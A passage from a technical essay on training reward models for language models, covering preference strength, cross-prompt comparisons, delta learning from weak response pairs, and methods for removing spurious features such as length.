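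The annotators also wrote down why they preferred a response. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write the justification before its verdict, and it scored 88.1%, while the same kind of model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. The justifications did not help in this form, even though they should be the most direct way to identify the contrast that mattered.

Preference strength can also be used to infer comparisons that nobody made. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by ranking the comparisons themselves from strongest preference to weakest and training the reward model to give stronger preferences larger margins. It ranks only comparisons whose strength measures are comparable, such as those by the same annotator. When a ranking contains only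 one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own ratings of strength added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times did not help, although they had been very informative when people judged the angles of bars. The researchers think the times were hard to interpret because annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications.

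None of these measures identifies the reason for a preference. Four annotators may agree on an answer because it is right or because it looks more polished, and a larger margin then trains the model to give more weight to whichever features differ between the two answers. Preference strength helps separate quality from polish only if the data also contain pairs in which the better answer is not the more polished one.

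### Comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues question the practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Responses to different prompts differ more in true reward on average, which in their theory makes annotators more accurate. In one example, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average reward varies between prompts as much as reward varies among responses to a single prompt, pairing responses across prompts raises this to 72.5%.

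The experiments used responses from six language models and 40,000 simulated comparisons per reward model, with a gold reward model in place of annotators. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better picks than training on comparisons within a prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were similar. Same-prompt training often failed to improve the picks at all when each pair contained the two middle-ranked of ten responses, but the choice of design made little difference when each pair contained the best and worst. Randomly sampled pairs had reward differences about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference datasets may often contain pairs whose responses are too similar for a reward model to learn much from them.

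Cross-prompt pairs also remove the prompt-only shift, because c(x) no longer cancels when the two prompts differ, and they link responses that would otherwise be unconnected. This supports the claim in the recovery answer that better-linked comparisons determine more of the score. But the gold model could compare any two responses by their scores, whereas a person may have no sensible way to decide whether a poem is better than an answer about tax. If the gold model learned from same-prompt pairs, its score differences between prompts are partly arbitrary, yet the simulated annotations were based on them.

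### Learning from pairs of weak responses

The delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues is the strongest claim for the value of contrasts. It holds that preference training on some pairs improves a model beyond the quality of the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the model can already write and imitating it would therefore not help.

In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it instead with DPO, on pairs of chosen and rejected responses from the same data, raised the average to 64.5. In another experiment, training the model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its average by 0.4 points,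 and training it with the labels reversed lowered it by 0.7.

Training on pairs of responses that differ in quality does not always improve a model. The team built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that the benefit grew with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But training a model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these runs, which may be harmful when both are much better than anything the model would write.

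A proof for logistic regression explains when weak pairs can help. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines between the true weights and the weights of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · q,

where q measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. For α₀ = 0.8, α_c = 0.5 and α_r = 0.3, the student improves if q is below 0.09, although both teachers are worse than the student. In 1,000 dimensions, unrelated errors would typically give a q of about 0.02 in size. A shared bias is not an unrelated error, however. If the better teacher also writes longer answers and the student already overrates length, q could be much larger.

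These results concern policies, and Geng and colleagues did not train separate reward models. A policy can already write good answers and may need only training to favor them. A reward model trained on weak pairs would have to rank answers that are better than any it had seen, and the policy that wrote 81 headings after learning to prefer three to two shows how far a learned direction can overshoot. The results show that a contrast can carry information about quality in general, but not that a scalar head would extract it.

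### Features that nobody varied

All these methods need a source of variation. Crome edits only the qualities that its language model lists. RRM and Crome's ties cover features that nobody listed, but only if existing responses differ in them. If every response in a dataset reflects secular values, reshuffling them will not produce a traditional one. Responses borrowed from other prompts make some features vary that were constant within each prompt, but the labels of those pairs reflect only whether a response is on topic, so they contain no judgement about those features.

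*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves which features can be recovered in an idealised setting. If a developer can measure a spurious attribute, such as length, and it affects the data strongly enough, the developer can recover the features unrelated to it. If the developer cannot name the attribute, differences between annotators can take its place. The proof then requires that every annotator uses all the features that matter and that no spurious feature influences every annotator. The paper notes that a feature the annotators ignore cannot in general be recovered, and that a spurious feature they all use cannot be distinguished from a real one.

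Crome's results on reWordBench come closest to testing features that the redesign did not target. With a Gemma 2 9B base model that read both responses together, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of transformation, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, though it had not trained on any of them. But the answers in its tied pairs already differed in many aspects of style, so some of these transformations may have resembled its training data. A stricter test would drop one quality, such as safety, from Crome's list, remove every original pair whose answers differ in that quality, and check whether the reward model still scores safe answers higher.
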